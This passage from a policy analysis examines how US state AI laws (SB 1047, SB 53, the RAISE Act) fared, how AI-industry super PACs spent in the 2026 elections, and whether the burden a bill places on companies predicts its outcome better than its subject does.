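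State laws on advanced models also had little to do with scandals. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, submit to audits and be able to shut them down. Most large AI companies and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. In both states, experts' warnings got a bill onto the agenda, and lobbying and the governor's veto power heavily influenced its terms.

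*The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (Brookings, 2025) predicted that as people learned of AI's abuses, "the political tides will turn" and regulation would follow. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Five weeks later the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, partly because senators wanted to protect state laws on children and artists. The prediction looked less accurate in December 2025, when Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court and draft a federal law to override them. However, he told officials that the federal law should not override state child safety laws.

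### The November elections

The 2026 elections tested whether AI had become important enough for candidates to lose votes over it. AI companies and investors funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposed strict regulation, and its rival Public First supported safeguards.

The best-documented contest was a Democratic primary in New York City, where one candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had written the RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June. He said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI," which may be true, but his defeat also showed other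 legislators that writing such a law could hurt them politically.

The industry then became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) writes that AI groups changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties. As of October 26, Leading the Future had spent just $7.4 million on general election races, while its network still had $34 million in cash.

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI groups lost, and that Public First called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Public First had an obvious interest in that interpretation. Republicans did badly overall that year, so many of these candidates might have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

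A widely quoted figure overstates the AI industry's defeat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calculates that cryptocurrency and AI groups together backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. But The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Unless the AI groups spent heavily in the last week, most of the $103 million must have come from cryptocurrency companies.

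Voters' main complaint about AI also had little to do with agents breaking into computers. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that anger over data centers helped shape key races. A new Congress could ease much of that anger by regulating electricity prices and construction permits, without changing how companies develop and test models. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that the election results made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

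### Do narrow laws pass more easily?

Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously and has passed nothing comparable on advanced models. These cases might seem to suggest that legislatures will act on visible harms to identifiable people, but not on the development of advanced models. The table compares seven American bills, and its entries on burden are rough judgments based on what each bill required.

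| Bill | Subject | Burden on AI companies or platforms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Sexual images | Moderate: remove images within 48 hours | Law, 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Sexual deepfakes | Low: mainly lets victims sue individuals | Passed the Senate in 2024 and 2026; the House did not vote on the 2024 version |
| SB 243 (California) | Companion chatbots | Moderate: suicide procedures, reminders and reports | Law, 2025 |
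| AB 1064 (California) | Companion chatbots for children | High: could keep products from minors | Vetoed, 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Advanced models | High: testing, audits and shutdown ability | Vetoed, 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Advanced models | Low: publish plans and report incidents | Law, 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Advanced models | Low after amendments | Law, 2025 |

Among these few bills, the burden on companies predicts the outcome better than the subject does. Governors vetoed both high-burden bills, although one would have protected children from a harm widely covered in the news and the other addressed catastrophes that had not happened. The three state laws that passed, two in California and one in New York, let companies keep selling their main products. Neither burden nor subject explains the failure of the DEFIANCE Act. It was narrow, popular and inexpensive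 for companies, but the House let it lapse.

Narrow rules often cost companies little, so the effects of narrowness and low cost are hard to separate. A rule about one kind of image affects a small part of a platform's business, while a rule about how a company trains its models could delay everything it sells. Visible victims may also help a rule pass by making a moderate burden acceptable, though the table can't show this. Without Berry and Mani, the platforms might have fought the 48-hour rule instead of endorsing it.

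A proper test would include the many narrow bills that never reached a vote. Researchers would record each bill's estimated cost, and whether it had identifiable victims, before they knew the bill's outcome. Australia's planned legislation will add an unusual case, because it would put substantial duties on developers of advanced models after a visible incident that, according to Albanese, harmed nobody.
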